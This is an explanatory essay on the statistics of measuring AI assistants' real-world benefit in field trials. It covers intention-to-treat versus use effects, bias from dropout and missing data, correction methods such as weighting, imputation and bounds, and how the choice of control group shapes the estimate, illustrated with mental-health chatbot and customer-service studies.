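# Measuring the real-world benefit of AI assistants when users drop out and controls are weak

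## What a field study of an AI assistant tries to estimate

A field study of an AI assistant measures what happens to people who are given a chatbot or similar tool in their ordinary lives or jobs, whether or not they use it. A benchmark scores a model's answers to fixed test questions and involves no users. Researchers have run field studies on mental health chatbots, customer service tools and online sales agents, and companies cite the results as evidence that a product helps. Those results are hard to interpret because people often stop using the assistant or stop answering the researchers, and the comparison group often gets nothing at all or has its own access to AI.

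*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety who used Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by the company Slingshot AI. Three of the five authors work or have worked for the company. After six weeks, 217 participants answered the questionnaires, and only 10 of them reported no progress on the goals they had set themselves. After ten weeks, 159 answered, and their average score on a depression scale from 0 to 27 was 10.2, compared with 15.5 for the full group at the start. Nearly everyone held a session in the first two weeks, but only 54% did so in weeks 7 to 10, and 35% at any point in the second half of the year. The study included only people who answered at least one follow-up, so the 299 exclude anyone who tried Ash and dropped out before then.

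Many of the people who kept answering felt better than they had when they signed up, but these figures don't show how they would have felt without Ash. Participants joined through advertisements and had to score at least 10 on a depression or anxiety scale. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many then recover somewhat whatever they do. A very bad score on one day is also partly bad luck, so the next score tends to be better (regression to the mean). A textbook chapter on trials of speech and language therapy, *Further potential for bias*, reports a small study of computerised comprehension training in which three children gave up the exercises. They had started with particularly low scores, and they still improved substantially on the final test.

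Hull and colleagues acknowledge that spontaneous recovery or a placebo effect could explain their result. They reply that the gains exceed the average improvement in the control groups of therapy trials, which they estimate at 16%. This is somewhat reassuring, but those control groups were different people, recruited by other researchers in different ways.

### The missing comparison

ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug trials, defines a treatment effect by comparing people's outcomes with what would have happened to the same people under the alternative. Each participant has two possible outcomes at week ten, with and without the assistant, and researchers see only one. The other, called the counterfactual, remains unobserved even if they collect more data on the same person.

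Random assignment lets a study estimate an assistant's average effect, though not its effect on any individual. If a coin flip determines who gets the assistant, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, in severity, motivation and everything nobody measured. The average outcome in the control group then estimates what the other group would have averaged without the assistant.

A randomised study still needs what trialists call an estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, for whom, compared with what, on which outcome, and when. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template sentence with blanks for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. It suggests that a claim that does not fit the template probably goes beyond the evidence.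 Hull and colleagues could fill in the population, the outcome and the period, but not the comparison. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) could fill in the comparison, because *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* reports a randomised trial of an AI-powered mental health app among 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress.

### Access, use and staying

Even with a control group, "does the assistant help?" can mean several things. A health service considering offering it to everyone wants to know whether access helps. Someone who intends to use it wants to know whether use helps. A company that surveys its loyal customers is asking whether the assistant helps people who keep using it.

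A hypothetical trial shows how much the answers can differ. Researchers randomise 2,000 people, offer the assistant to half and nothing to the rest, and measure well-being eight weeks later on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody in the control group can get the assistant, and everybody answers the final questionnaire.

| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the assistant, used it | 600 | 57 |
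| Assigned to the assistant, never used it | 400 | 47 |
| Assigned to the assistant, all | 1,000 | 53 |
| Control, all | 1,000 | 50 |

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcome between the groups as assigned, regardless of use:

Intention-to-treat effect = mean outcome of everyone assigned to the assistant − mean outcome of everyone assigned to the control

Here the effect of access is 53 − 50 = 3 points. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a trial of an AI sales agent on commercial websites, uses this effect as its primary estimand on the ground that it directly answers the deployment question.

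The 3-point difference includes the 400 people who never opened the assistant. A per-protocol analysis leaves them out, keeping only people who followed the plan, and gives 57 − 50 = 7 points. This overstates the benefit because it removes non-users from only one group. The control group still includes people who would not have opened the assistant, and they lower its average. They can't be identified because they were never offered the assistant. Random assignment had made the groups alike, but who remains in the assistant group now depends on the participants' own choices.

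The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in heart attack survivors, shows how large the resulting error can be. The figures come from the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*. Among patients assigned to the drug clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took most of their pills died within five years, against 24.6% of those who took fewer. The gap was even larger in the placebo group, at 15.1% against 28.2%, because people who take their pills reliably differ from people who don't. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start barely changed the placebo group's gap. A later reanalysis removed most of it, but only by also adjusting for what happened to patients after assignment. When all patients were compared as assigned, 18.2% died in the clofibrate group and 19.4% in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

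### From access to use

Randomisation does allow an estimate for users, by a less direct route. In the invented trial the 1,000 people with access fall into two kinds: 60% who use the assistant if they get it and 40% who do not. Because a coin divided the participants, the control group should contain about the same mixture. Suppose that being offered the assistant changes nothing for someone who never opens it. The 40% then contribute nothing to the difference between the groups, and the whole 3 points comes from the 60%:

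3 = 0.6 × effect on users + 0.4 × 0

so the effect on users is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points. In general,

Effect of use = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using in the assistant group − share using in the control group)

If 10% of the control group had found the assistant on their own, the divisor would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 6 points. In that case, the formula also requires that nobody does the opposite of what their assignment encourages. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named the result the local average treatment effect. It is "local" because it averages only over the people whose use the assignment changed, and it may not hold for people who would use the assistant in any case or for people who never would.

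The weak point is the assumption that assignment has no effect of its own, which economists call the exclusion restriction. People given a well-being app may also get weekly reminders to think about their well-being. If those reminders raised the 400 non-users by 1 point each, users would account for only 2.6 of the 3 points, and the effect of assignment on them would be about 4.3 points instead of 5. Part of that 4.3 would also be due to the reminders.

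*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of both access and use from a trial at the online retailer Alibaba. The company randomised 5,940 human customer service agents and gave 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and on an average day they used one in 29% of their chats. Access cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%, and use cut it by 27.6%. Customer ratings, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.042 with access and by 0.184 with use. The smaller figures are the better guide for a manager who expects staff to take up the tool as these agents did. The larger ones are the effect of going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in all, which only 6.2% of the agents with access did.

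Agents with lower ratings before the trial used the assistant more, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been biased against the tool. The bias among the heart patients ran the other way, and nobody could have known the direction in advance. Ni and colleagues also checked the exclusion restriction by looking at the 17.9% of agents with access who never used a suggestion, and found no significant effect on them. That group was only about 500 people, so the check could have missed a small effect. Agents who read the diagnosis and then typed a reply from scratch also counted as non-users, so if reading alone helped, the estimated effect of use is too large.

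Dividing by the share of users goes wrong more easily when the effect is a percentage. *Selling in the Wild* does this division as an illustration but warns that it does not identify the relative effect on the visitors who engaged. Suppose an agent raises revenue by 3%, from $10.00 to $10.30 per visitor, and one visitor in ten talks to it. Dividing 3% by one tenth gives 30%. Dividing the $0.30 increase the same way gives $3 for each visitor who engaged. If those visitors would have spent $30 each without the agent, their spending rose by 10%.

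The effect on those who stay is harder still to estimate. Suppose 200 of the 600 users in the invented trial are still active in week eight, with an average score of 62. A survey of remaining users would give the company a flattering figure, 12 points above the control group, but nobody knows which control participants would have stayed. The randomised comparison gives only the total gain, 3 points for each of 1,000 people, or 3,000 points to divide between the 200 who stayed and the 400 who tried the assistant and quit. The stayers gained an average of 15 points if the quitters gained nothing, but nothing if the quitters gained an average of 7.5. *Further potential for bias* points out that some people give up an intervention because they are doing so well that they no longer need it, so the second case is possible. If the assistant made the quitters worse, the stayers gained more than 15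 points on average, while the average effect of access is still 3.

### Non-use and dropout

Everyone in the invented trial answered the last questionnaire, including the 400 who never opened the assistant. This rarely happens in real studies. In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) observed that in any trial of an internet health program, a substantial share of participants leave or stop using it. He distinguished nonusage attrition, in which people stop using the program, from dropout attrition, in which the researchers lose contact with them. Here they are called non-use and dropout.

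Of 19,607 people who came to the open website, 97 finished all five modules. In a randomised trial of the same program, in which research assistants contacted participants, 41 of 182 did. Eysenbach suspected that dropout usually follows non-use, because people who lose interest in a program soon lose interest in its questionnaires. But people who stop using a program can still answer its questionnaires. In the Ash pilot, 185 people answered at twelve months, more than at ten weeks, although only 106 had used the chatbot in the previous six months.

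The distinction matters because intention-to-treat analysis deals with non-use but not dropout. The average includes people who ignored the assistant but completed the final survey, while those who skipped the survey have no outcome to include. In *Missing Data and Intention-to-Treat Analyses*, a chapter of a textbook on clinical trials, Wang, Li and colleagues call it a common misconception that the analysis is unbiased whatever data are missing. In the invented trial, suppose that half of the 400 non-users skip the final survey and everyone else answers. The assistant group's average rises from 53 to 54.5, and the apparent effect of access rises from 3 points to 4.5, though nobody's well-being has changed.

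Eysenbach recommended an intention-to-treat analysis that assumes negative or neutral outcomes for everyone who drops out, and called it the only chance of avoiding the bias. But that assumption is a guess about the missing outcomes, and whether it is cautious depends on why people left and how the control group fared.

### Saying in advance what happens to people who stop

Drug trialists had run these problems together for decades, and the ICH guideline of 2019, known as E9(R1), obliges them to keep the problems apart. Stopping the treatment is what ICH calls an intercurrent event, something that happens after treatment starts and changes what the later measurements mean. The estimand has to state how the trial treats it. Leaving the study is a missing-data problem, which belongs to the analysis. ICH describes five ways of handling intercurrent events. For a participant who stops using an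 assistant in week three of an eight-week trial, they come to this:

- Treatment policy: use the week-eight score regardless. This corresponds to the intention-to-treat effect.
- Hypothetical: estimate the score the person would have had if they had carried on. ICH considers this poorly defined unless the trialists explain under what conditions the person would have carried on.
- Composite: make stopping part of the outcome, for instance by counting it as a failure.
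- While on treatment: use the scores up to week three.
- Principal stratum: confine the question to a kind of person, such as those who would keep using the assistant if they got it. The effect of use also belongs here, since it concerns people whose use depends on their assignment.

The ICH guideline doesn't fit software perfectly. *Topics requiring clarification* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists questions from statisticians who have worked with the guideline for more than five years. They point out that it counts only events after treatment begins, and ask whether it should count them from assignment instead. This matters in a trial of an app, because the most common event may be that people never open it. They also find the treatment policy definition contradictory, since ICH calls the event irrelevant and then, a paragraph later, part of the treatment. The second reading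 makes more sense for someone who leaves the assistant under test for a rival chatbot, because the estimate is then the effect of being offered this assistant when others are available.

ICH also asks trialists to record why data are missing. A participant recorded as lost to follow-up may have stopped because the treatment was not working, and the estimand can cover that event.

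## How dropout biases the estimate and how far it can be corrected

If the people who drop out of a study are just like those who stay, dropout only makes the study smaller, but usually nobody knows whether they are alike. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to an AI assistant and 1,000 to a control group, and the assistant makes no difference to anyone, so 500 people in each group get better. In the control group, 90% answer the final survey, whether or not they got better. In the AI group, 90% of those who improved answer it but only 60% of the rest do, perhaps because they see little point in answering questions about a chatbot that didn't seem to help them.

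The researchers receive 900 answers from the control group and 750 from the AI group, and 450 in each group come from people who improved. The survey therefore shows improvement rates of 50% for the control group and 60% for the AI group, a gain of 10 percentage points, while the true intention-to-treat effect is zero.

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomised trials of mental health chatbots and estimated that 21.84% of people in the chatbot groups left before the final assessment, and 26.59% in trials longer than eight weeks. In shorter trials, the odds of leaving were about 1.2 times as high in the chatbot group as in the control group, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. In longer trials, they were 1.3 times as high. (The paper labels these figures log odds ratios, but they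 only make sense as plain odds ratios.) The search for trials ended in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

*Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022* pooled 14 chatbot trials and found no overall difference in how many people stayed (ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.95 to 1.03). The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. At the low end of that interval, if 80% of a control group stays, 76% of the chatbot group does, and its odds of leaving are about 1.26 times as high as the control group's.

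The gap in the invented trial, 25% against 10%, is much wider than these averages, but individual trials can have even wider gaps. In *Efficacy of micro-video psychological training camp for reducing depression and anxiety*, 36.08% of the training group and 8.41% of the control group had dropped out by the end of the programme. One person counted as lost had started taking medication. ICH calls this an intercurrent event, and it is not a reason to stop measuring someone.

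### False gains, hidden gains and hidden harm

The direction of the error depends on who drops out. The table changes only the AI group. In the control group, half of the members still improve and 90% still answer.

| Truly improved in the AI group | True effect | Who answers in the AI group | Improved among those who answer | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 90% of the improved, 60% of the rest | 60% | +10 |
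| 40% | −10 | 90% of the improved, 60% of the rest | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | +10 | 60% of the improved, 90% of the rest | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 60% of the improved, 90% of the rest | 40% | −10 |

In the second row, the assistant leaves 100 people worse off than they would have been, and the survey misses this completely because those people don't answer. In the third row, the assistant works, but people who feel better stop answering the researchers' emails, so the survey doesn't show a real gain of 10 points.

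People who expect to gain the most can also refuse to take part, because they might be assigned to the control group. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, encountered this in its experiments with software developers, some of whom did not want to work without AI. Randomisation still gives a fair comparison among those who take part. But their average gain is smaller than that of everyone the researchers wanted to study, and a more careful final survey cannot correct this.

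The estimate can also be biased when dropout is equal in the two groups. Suppose the AI group behaves as in the first row, while people in the control group who recover on their own lose interest, so that only 60% of improved members answer, compared with 90% of the rest. Each group then loses 25% of its members. Among those who answer, 60% of the AI group and 40% of the control group have improved, a false gain of 20 points. A researcher who checks only whether the dropout rates differ will miss this bias.

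Wang and colleagues describe a subtler problem, which arises even when the same kind of person leaves both groups. Suppose each group has 500 people with mild symptoms and 500 with severe ones, and the assistant raises the share who improve by 20 percentage points among the mild cases but does nothing for the severe ones. The average effect is 10 points. If half of the severe cases leave each group, for reasons unrelated to how they fared, the estimate rises to about 13 points. That is the correct effect for people like those who stayed, but the trial set out to estimate the effect for everyone it assigned.

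### Three assumptions about missing answers

Statisticians sort missing data into three types by what determines whether an answer is missing: missing completely at random, missing at random, and missing not at random. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, calls these names "convoluted terminology", and "missing at random" misleads most people.

Data are missing completely at random if the missing answers have nothing to do with the person or the outcome, as when a computer fault wipes every tenth record. The remaining answers are then a random sample of all the answers, and comparing them gives an unbiased but less precise estimate. *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* reports a case close to this, in which a failure in the assessment software contributed to the loss of one questionnaire for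 105 of 200 participants at six weeks, although other questionnaires from the same time point survived.

Data are missing at random, in the statistical sense, if the researchers recorded the traits that determine who leaves. For example, younger or more depressed people may leave more often, so the missing answers differ on average from the others. But among people of the same age and initial level of depression, those who leave have the same average outcomes as those who stay, so researchers can use the recorded traits to correct the estimate.

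Data are missing not at random if the chance that an answer is missing depends on the unseen outcome, even after allowing for everything recorded. In the invented trial, two people in the AI group may have the same age, sex and initial severity, but only the one who improved responds.

The researchers cannot tell from their data which of these holds. Write *a* for the share of the 250 missing people in the AI group who improved, and *c* for the same share among the 100 missing people in the control group. Counting everyone, the effect in percentage points is

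effect = 100 × [(450 + 250*a*) − (450 + 100*c*)] ÷ 1,000 = 25*a* − 10*c*

Everything in this equation is known except *a* and *c*. If the missing people did as well as the others in their group, *a* is 0.6, *c* is 0.5 and the effect is 10 points. If only a fifth of the missing AI users improved, which is what really happened, *a* is 0.2 and the effect is zero. If none of the missing AI users improved, the effect is −5 points, meaning the assistant did harm. All three situations produce the same 1,650 answers, so any statistical test on those answers gives the same result whichever situation is true.

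Tests can sometimes show that data are not missing completely at random. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports a trial in which 51 of 285 participants had dropped out by the one-month follow-up, significantly more of them from the chatbot group. Those who left were not a random sample, because they had started out more anxious and more depressed than those who stayed, averaging 9.57 against 7.03 on a 27-point depression scale. Since the researchers held no exit survey, they do not know why anyone withdrew, or whether initial depression and anxiety fully explain it.

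Passing a test means much less. The gratitude trial used Little's test, which checks whether people with different patterns of missing answers differ in the answers they did give. The p-value was 0.059, and the researchers concluded that they need not reject the assumption of data missing completely at random. A p-value just above the usual threshold is weak support for that assumption, and the test cannot check outcomes nobody recorded. By six months the trial was following only the intervention group, and 51 of its 100 members gave no questionnaire data on the main outcome. The micro-video trial's researchers were reassured to find few significant differences at the start between people who stayed and people who left. In the invented trial, leavers and stayers could match perfectly at the start and the false gain would still be there.

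Only new information, for example from tracing a random sample of the people who left, can solve this problem. All other methods rely on an assumption about *a* and *c*, and differ in the form it takes.

### Weighting and multiple imputation

Both methods assume that data are missing at random. In an example where one works, suppose the researchers recorded at the start whether each participant's symptoms were mild or severe. Each group has 500 mild cases and 500 severe ones. With or without the assistant, 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones improve. In the AI group, all the mild cases answer the final survey but only half of the severe cases do, and the severe cases who answer improve at the same rate as those who don't.

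| AI group | Assigned | Answered | Improved among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild at the start | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Severe at the start | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 450 |

As in the original example, 450 of the 500 people who improved answer, as do 300 of the 500 who did not improve. Here, however, severity explains the whole difference in response rates.

Inverse probability weighting gives each person who answers a weight of one divided by the chance that someone like them answers. In the AI group, mild cases count once. Only half of the severe cases answered, so each counts twice, standing in for one who left. The weighted AI group has 400 + 2 × 50 = 500 improved people out of 1,000, or 50%. The control group's result doesn't change, because 90% of both mild and severe cases answered, so the false gain disappears. As Wang and colleagues explain, the method requires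 that dropout creates no further selection among people with the same measured traits. It also needs enough people to answer in every category. If only five of 100 severe cases had answered, each would stand for 20 people, and one chance recovery would change the result substantially.

Multiple imputation fills in the missing answers instead. The researchers use data from people who answered to build a model that predicts improvement from the recorded traits, then use it to draw a plausible answer for each person who didn't. They repeat this many times, often 100, and analyse each completed dataset. The estimate is the average of the results, and its margin of error includes the variation between datasets to account for uncertainty about the missing answers. Here all 250 missing people are severe cases with a predicted 20% chance of improvement, so about 50 of them improve in each dataset.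 The estimated improvement rate for the AI group is again 50%. Many trials of apps use a maximum likelihood model in place of imputation, which relies on the same assumption.

If nobody recorded severity, or if severity has nothing to do with who leaves, the same methods fail without warning. Weighting gives everyone who answered the same weight. The imputation model is fitted to the 750 AI users who answered, 60% of whom improved, so it fills in about 150 improvements among the 250 who are missing. The dataset now covers all 1,000 people in each group, but it still shows the same false gain of 10 points.

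Small choices in the imputation model also matter. A model that ignores which group people belong to gives every missing person a 54.5% chance of improving, the average over both groups. This shrinks the false gain to about 8 points without correcting the cause of the bias. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guideline for reporting finished trials, tells researchers to list the variables in the imputation model and to report whether they imputed the groups separately.

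The methods work better the more researchers know about the people who left. Studies of AI assistants may have an advantage, because the assistants log when a person last used them and often what that person wrote. Someone whose last conversation was an angry complaint probably didn't improve much. But people on a waiting list leave no such log, so researchers would know much more about the dropouts in one group than in the other.

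### Counting the missing as failures

A much older method uses no model and assumes the worst outcome for everyone who left. Smoking cessation trials long counted every missing participant as a smoker, and Eysenbach similarly advised assuming negative or neutral outcomes. Assuming the worst sets both *a* and *c* to zero. In the invented trial, this gives 45% in each group and an estimated effect of zero, which happens to be correct.

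Counting missing people as failures gives the right answer only by luck. In the third row of the earlier table, the assistant truly helps and the people who feel better stop answering. The AI group has 360 known improvements and the control group 450, so the rule turns a real gain of 10 points into an apparent loss of 9. When the control group has the higher dropout, for instance because people tire of waiting, the rule adds false failures mostly among the controls and makes the assistant look better than it is. The assumption, which researchers call conservative, is conservative only when the treatment group loses more people.

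### Worst-case and Lee bounds

Instead of choosing values for *a* and *c*, researchers can report the result for every possible value. The effect, 25*a* − 10*c*, is lowest when none of the missing AI users improved and all of the missing control participants did, which gives −10 points. It is highest in the reverse case, at +25. These worst-case bounds assume nothing about why people left. They need random assignment, an outcome with a known minimum and maximum, and nothing else. (Chance variation widens the range further in a real trial.)

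The range is 35 points wide, which is the 25% dropout in one group plus the 10% in the other. The method therefore needs low dropout to give a useful answer. If both groups lost 10%, and 60% of AI users and 50% of controls who answered had improved, the bounds would run from −1 to +19 points, and the trial could not rule out zero benefit. With 5% dropout in each group, they would run from +4.5 to +14.5. *The effectiveness of online acceptance and commitment therapy-based interventions* mentions a trial that lost 86.7% of its intervention group, so the bounds on any yes-or-no outcome would be at least 86.7 points wide. Outcomes without a natural limit, such as revenue per customer, have no worst-case bounds unless the researchers impose a limit.

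Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, are narrower because they add an assumption and address a more limited question. The assumption is that assignment to the AI group affects whether people answer in only one direction. Here, it may discourage some people from answering but never leads anyone to answer who otherwise wouldn't.

If so, every one of the 750 people who answered in the AI group would also have answered in the control group. The 900 who answered in the control group are a mixture. About 750 of them would have answered in either group, and the other 150 answered only because they were in the control group. Nobody can say which 150 they are, but they make up one sixth of the control answers, and the researchers can consider the two extremes:

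- If all 150 had improved, removing them leaves 300 improved out of 750, or 40%. The effect is then 60 − 40 = +20 points.
- If none had improved, removing them leaves 450 out of 750, or 60%. The effect is then zero.

When answers have a numerical score, researchers compare the averages after removing the highest-scoring sixth of the control answers, and again after removing the lowest-scoring sixth instead. The true effect in the example is zero, the lower end of the range from 0 to +20.

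Lee bounds that start at zero don't prove that the assistant did no harm, because they cover only the 75% of people who would answer in either group. The assistant could have harmed the people it drove away, for example by upsetting them, without changing the bounds.

The assumption about direction can also fail. An app's friendly reminders may keep some people answering while its poor advice drives others away. In the example with 25% dropout in each group, assignment to AI made people who improved more likely to answer and everyone else less likely. Because the response rates are equal, there is nothing to trim, and both Lee bounds are +20 points even though the true effect is zero. Angelucci and colleagues also report bounds for their trial in Mexico, which had dropout too.

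### Tipping-point analysis

Bounds give assumptions that nobody would defend the same weight as plausible ones. A tipping-point analysis calculates how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion, and the reader then judges whether such a difference is likely.

Suppose the 100 missing control participants improved at the same rate as those who answered, so *c* is 0.5. The effect is then 25*a* − 5 percentage points, where *a* is the share of missing AI users who improved. If they did as well as the AI users who answered, *a* is 0.6 and the gain is 10 points. At 0.4 the gain is 5 points, and at 0.2 it is zero. If 70% of the missing control participants improved instead, the gain is zero when *a* is 0.28.

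A figure of 20% is plausible, since many people who give up on a chatbot do so because it isn't helping, and in this example it is the true figure. A careful reader would therefore consider the survey result fragile. The analysis can't show more than that, but it narrows the debate from missing data in general to one number, which exit interviews or usage logs might help estimate.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in online discussions between three people. In the first of two studies, the facilitator followed instructions that experts had written for each task. In the second, it followed rules that an AI had worked out from the first study's discussions. Participants in the second study rated the facilitator lower on whether it made the discussion more productive (3.66 out of 5, against 3.96 in the first). Dropout could have produced the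 lower rating if satisfied participants had left the second study or dissatisfied participants had left the first.

Liu and colleagues replaced every missing rating in both studies with 5, the highest possible score. The newer facilitator still scored lower, at 3.99 against 4.15. To close the gap, the missing ratings in the second study would have had to average 5.65, which is above the maximum.

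The result is strong but less absolute than it looks, because the calculation assumes every missing rating in the first study was 5. The published averages imply that about 18% of ratings were missing in the first study and 25% in the second, even though Liu and colleagues describe retention as, if anything, higher in the second. If the missing people in the first study had averaged 3.96, like those who answered, the tipping point would fall to about 4.9. Nearly everyone missing from the second study would still have had to give full marks, while those who answered averaged 3.66. Dropout therefore remains an unlikely explanation.

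The analysis does not address the comparison's other weakness, which is that participants were not randomised between the two studies. People in the second study expected less from an AI facilitator before using it, and adjusting for those expectations reduced the deficit from 0.30 to about 0.2.

### How much dropout is too much

Reviewers who go through hundreds of trials need a quicker rule. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education programme that rates the evidence for teaching methods, has one that considers both overall dropout and the difference in dropout between the groups, because, according to a Clearinghouse paper on the standard, both can make the people who answer in one group systematically different from those who answer in the other.

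The rule is based on a statistical model of how strongly dropout relates to outcomes, with values chosen to fit several randomised trials in education. The model predicts how much bias a given combination of dropout rates would produce. The Clearinghouse calls dropout low if the expected bias is below 0.05 standard deviations and high otherwise. For an outcome that half of the participants achieve, 0.05 standard deviations is 2.5 percentage points.

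Reviewers choose between two sets of limits. They use the optimistic limits if the programme is unlikely to affect who leaves, such as a supplementary lesson during school hours, and the cautious ones if it might, as with voluntary classes after school. If they can't defend either choice, they must take the cautious limits. The handbook gives the largest acceptable gap for each level of overall dropout, for example:

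| Overall dropout | Largest gap, cautious | Largest gap, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 points | 10.9 points |
| 20% | 5.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 30% | 4.1 points | 8.2 points |
| 40% | 2.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 3.7 points |
| 60% | none | 1.4 points |

The invented trial has 17.5% overall dropout and a 15-point gap in dropout between arms. That gap exceeds both limits at that dropout rate, which are just under 6 points and just over 10. The micro-video trial has 21.57% overall dropout and a gap of nearly 28 points, which exceeds the limits by far more.

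For some trials, the choice of limits determines whether the dropout is acceptable. *Effects of the Digital App* reports that 41.7% of the app group and 37.5% of the control group dropped out of a trial of the dementia app SMART4MD. Overall dropout of about 40% with a gap of 4.2 points is acceptable under the optimistic limits but too high under the cautious ones. An app that people use at home and can abandon without telling anyone seems closer to the after-school class, so the cautious limits look right to me for most trials of AI assistants.

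A trial with high dropout can still earn the Clearinghouse's middle rating if the people who remain in the two groups were similar at the start. This check protects against bias from recorded traits, but it can't detect data missing not at random. The dropout limits can also miss severe bias. The trial with 25% dropout in each group has no gap between groups and counts as low-dropout under either set of limits, yet its false gain of 20 points is eight times the bias that the standard allows. The assumptions behind the limits come from education, and they may not hold when one group has an app and the other has nothing. Meeting the limits therefore means that serious bias is unlikely if people leave for the kinds of reasons they leave school programmes.

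### What trials have done about it

Researchers have known about these methods for decades, but for a long time app trials hardly used them. In 2021 a team re-examined 36 randomised trials of smartphone mental health programmes, all with passive controls, that Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz had collected. Dropout averaged 23.3% in the app groups and 15.4% in the control groups, and the odds of leaving were about twice as high with an app. The imbalance was worse in larger trials, which carry the most weight in pooled results. Of the 34 trials with any dropout, 11 tested whether it differed between the groups. Half of the 36 used multiple imputation or maximum likelihood, which assume that data are missing at random, and none tested how the results would change if that assumption were wrong.

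The same team ran such an analysis on a trial of a meditation app with 343 participants. The final questionnaire was missing for 60.1% of the people with the app and 41.7% of those on the waiting list. The team imputed the missing distress scores, made each imputed score worse by a fixed amount, and repeated the comparison with larger and larger amounts. The app's advantage was 0.34 standard deviations with no penalty and 0.24 with a penalty of 0.8 standard deviations. At a penalty of 1.1, it was no longer statistically significant. A simpler method, which gave every missing person the same fixed change in distress, reached its tipping point much earlier, between 0.2 and 0.5. Assuming the worst observed change for everyone missing reversed the result.

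The team applied the penalty to the missing people in both groups, so most of it cancels out, and the app group falls behind only because more of its scores are missing. If people leave the app because it disappointed them but leave the waiting list because they are bored with questionnaires, the penalty should apply only to the app group. Increasing the penalty would then shrink the app's advantage more than three times as fast, because the penalty would be multiplied by the 60% of the app group whose scores are missing instead of by the 18-point difference in missing scores between the groups.

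It is harder to establish whether practice has improved since then, because the newer evidence comes from single trials and neighbouring fields. Formal expectations have risen, though. *CONSORT 2025* calls for researchers to state and justify the assumptions about missing data behind their main and sensitivity analyses.

Some trials now test whether their results hold if the people who dropped out did worse than the main analysis assumes. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* compared a self-help book and a digital programme with a waiting list, for students with social anxiety. The researchers applied penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations to the missing scores. The book kept its advantage in every scenario, while some of the digital programme's results lost statistical significance at the two larger penalties. The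 researchers had some freedom in choosing this analysis because they decided on it after seeing the data, but it is more informative than any analysis in the 36 earlier trials.

Other recent work suggests that most researchers still don't do this. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* audited 61 registry studies, not app trials, that used patients' own reports of their health. Researchers described no strategy for missing data in 39% of the studies. They considered data missing not at random in some way in 30%, but 13 of those 18 studies offered only informal checks, such as a remark that the data were probably not missing completely at random. In the SMART4MD trial, researchers found that people who dropped out differed from those who stayed in age, cognitive decline and their carers' burden, and used multiple imputation as a sensitivity analysis. That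 can correct for the recorded differences, but it still assumes that no unrecorded differences mattered.

Experiments with current AI models often check for dropout bias only by comparing dropout rates between groups. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether a warning makes people harder for a chatbot to persuade. In their second study, 7.9% of the control group left after randomisation, compared with 10.3% of those who saw a general warning and 11.6% of those who were also told which way the chatbot would argue. They found one borderline significant difference in dropout rates, and excluding the group concerned barely changed the pooled result. With about 10% dropout and a gap of under 4 points, the study is well within even the Clearinghouse's cautious limits, so relying on these checks probably did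 little harm. Doing so would be much riskier in a trial that follows people for weeks and loses a quarter of them.

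## What a control group removes from the estimate

Even if nobody drops out of a trial, its estimate of benefit can be misleading, because the estimate depends as much on the control group as on the people who got the assistant. For example, the same chatbot may help people much more than a waiting list but no more than a self-help leaflet.

Suppose people with depression use an AI assistant for eight weeks, and their average score on a 27-point depression scale falls from 16 to 10. The 6 points might break down like this:

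- Natural recovery and regression to the mean, 2.5 points. Both would have happened without any help.
- Being surveyed, 0.5 points. Answering questions about mood every week may help people notice what upsets them, or they may simply give milder answers once the questions are familiar.
- Attention and novelty, 1 point. The assistant is new, sends daily messages and fills time that people might have spent worrying.
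- Expectation, 1 point. People who believe a product will help may feel better, or say they do.
- The assistant's own contribution, 1 point. This is what its particular advice and exercises add.

The figures are invented. No study of a single group could measure the five parts separately, because every participant gets all of them at once. A control group that shares some of these parts removes them from the difference between the groups. The table assumes that the parts simply add up and that waiting does no harm.

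| Control group gets | Parts removed | Estimate in the example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list (the assistant comes after the study) | Recovery, regression, surveys | 3 points | Whether any new activity would have done as well, and whether waiting changed people |
| Surveys only | The same, without the promise of later help | 3 points | Whether any new activity would have done as well |
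| Information leaflet or e-book | The same, plus some attention and expectation | Between 1 and 3, less if the leaflet itself works | Whether the gain comes from the advice or from having something to talk to |
| Sham chatbot | Everything but the ingredient missing from the sham | 1 point | Whether the assistant beats help people could get elsewhere |
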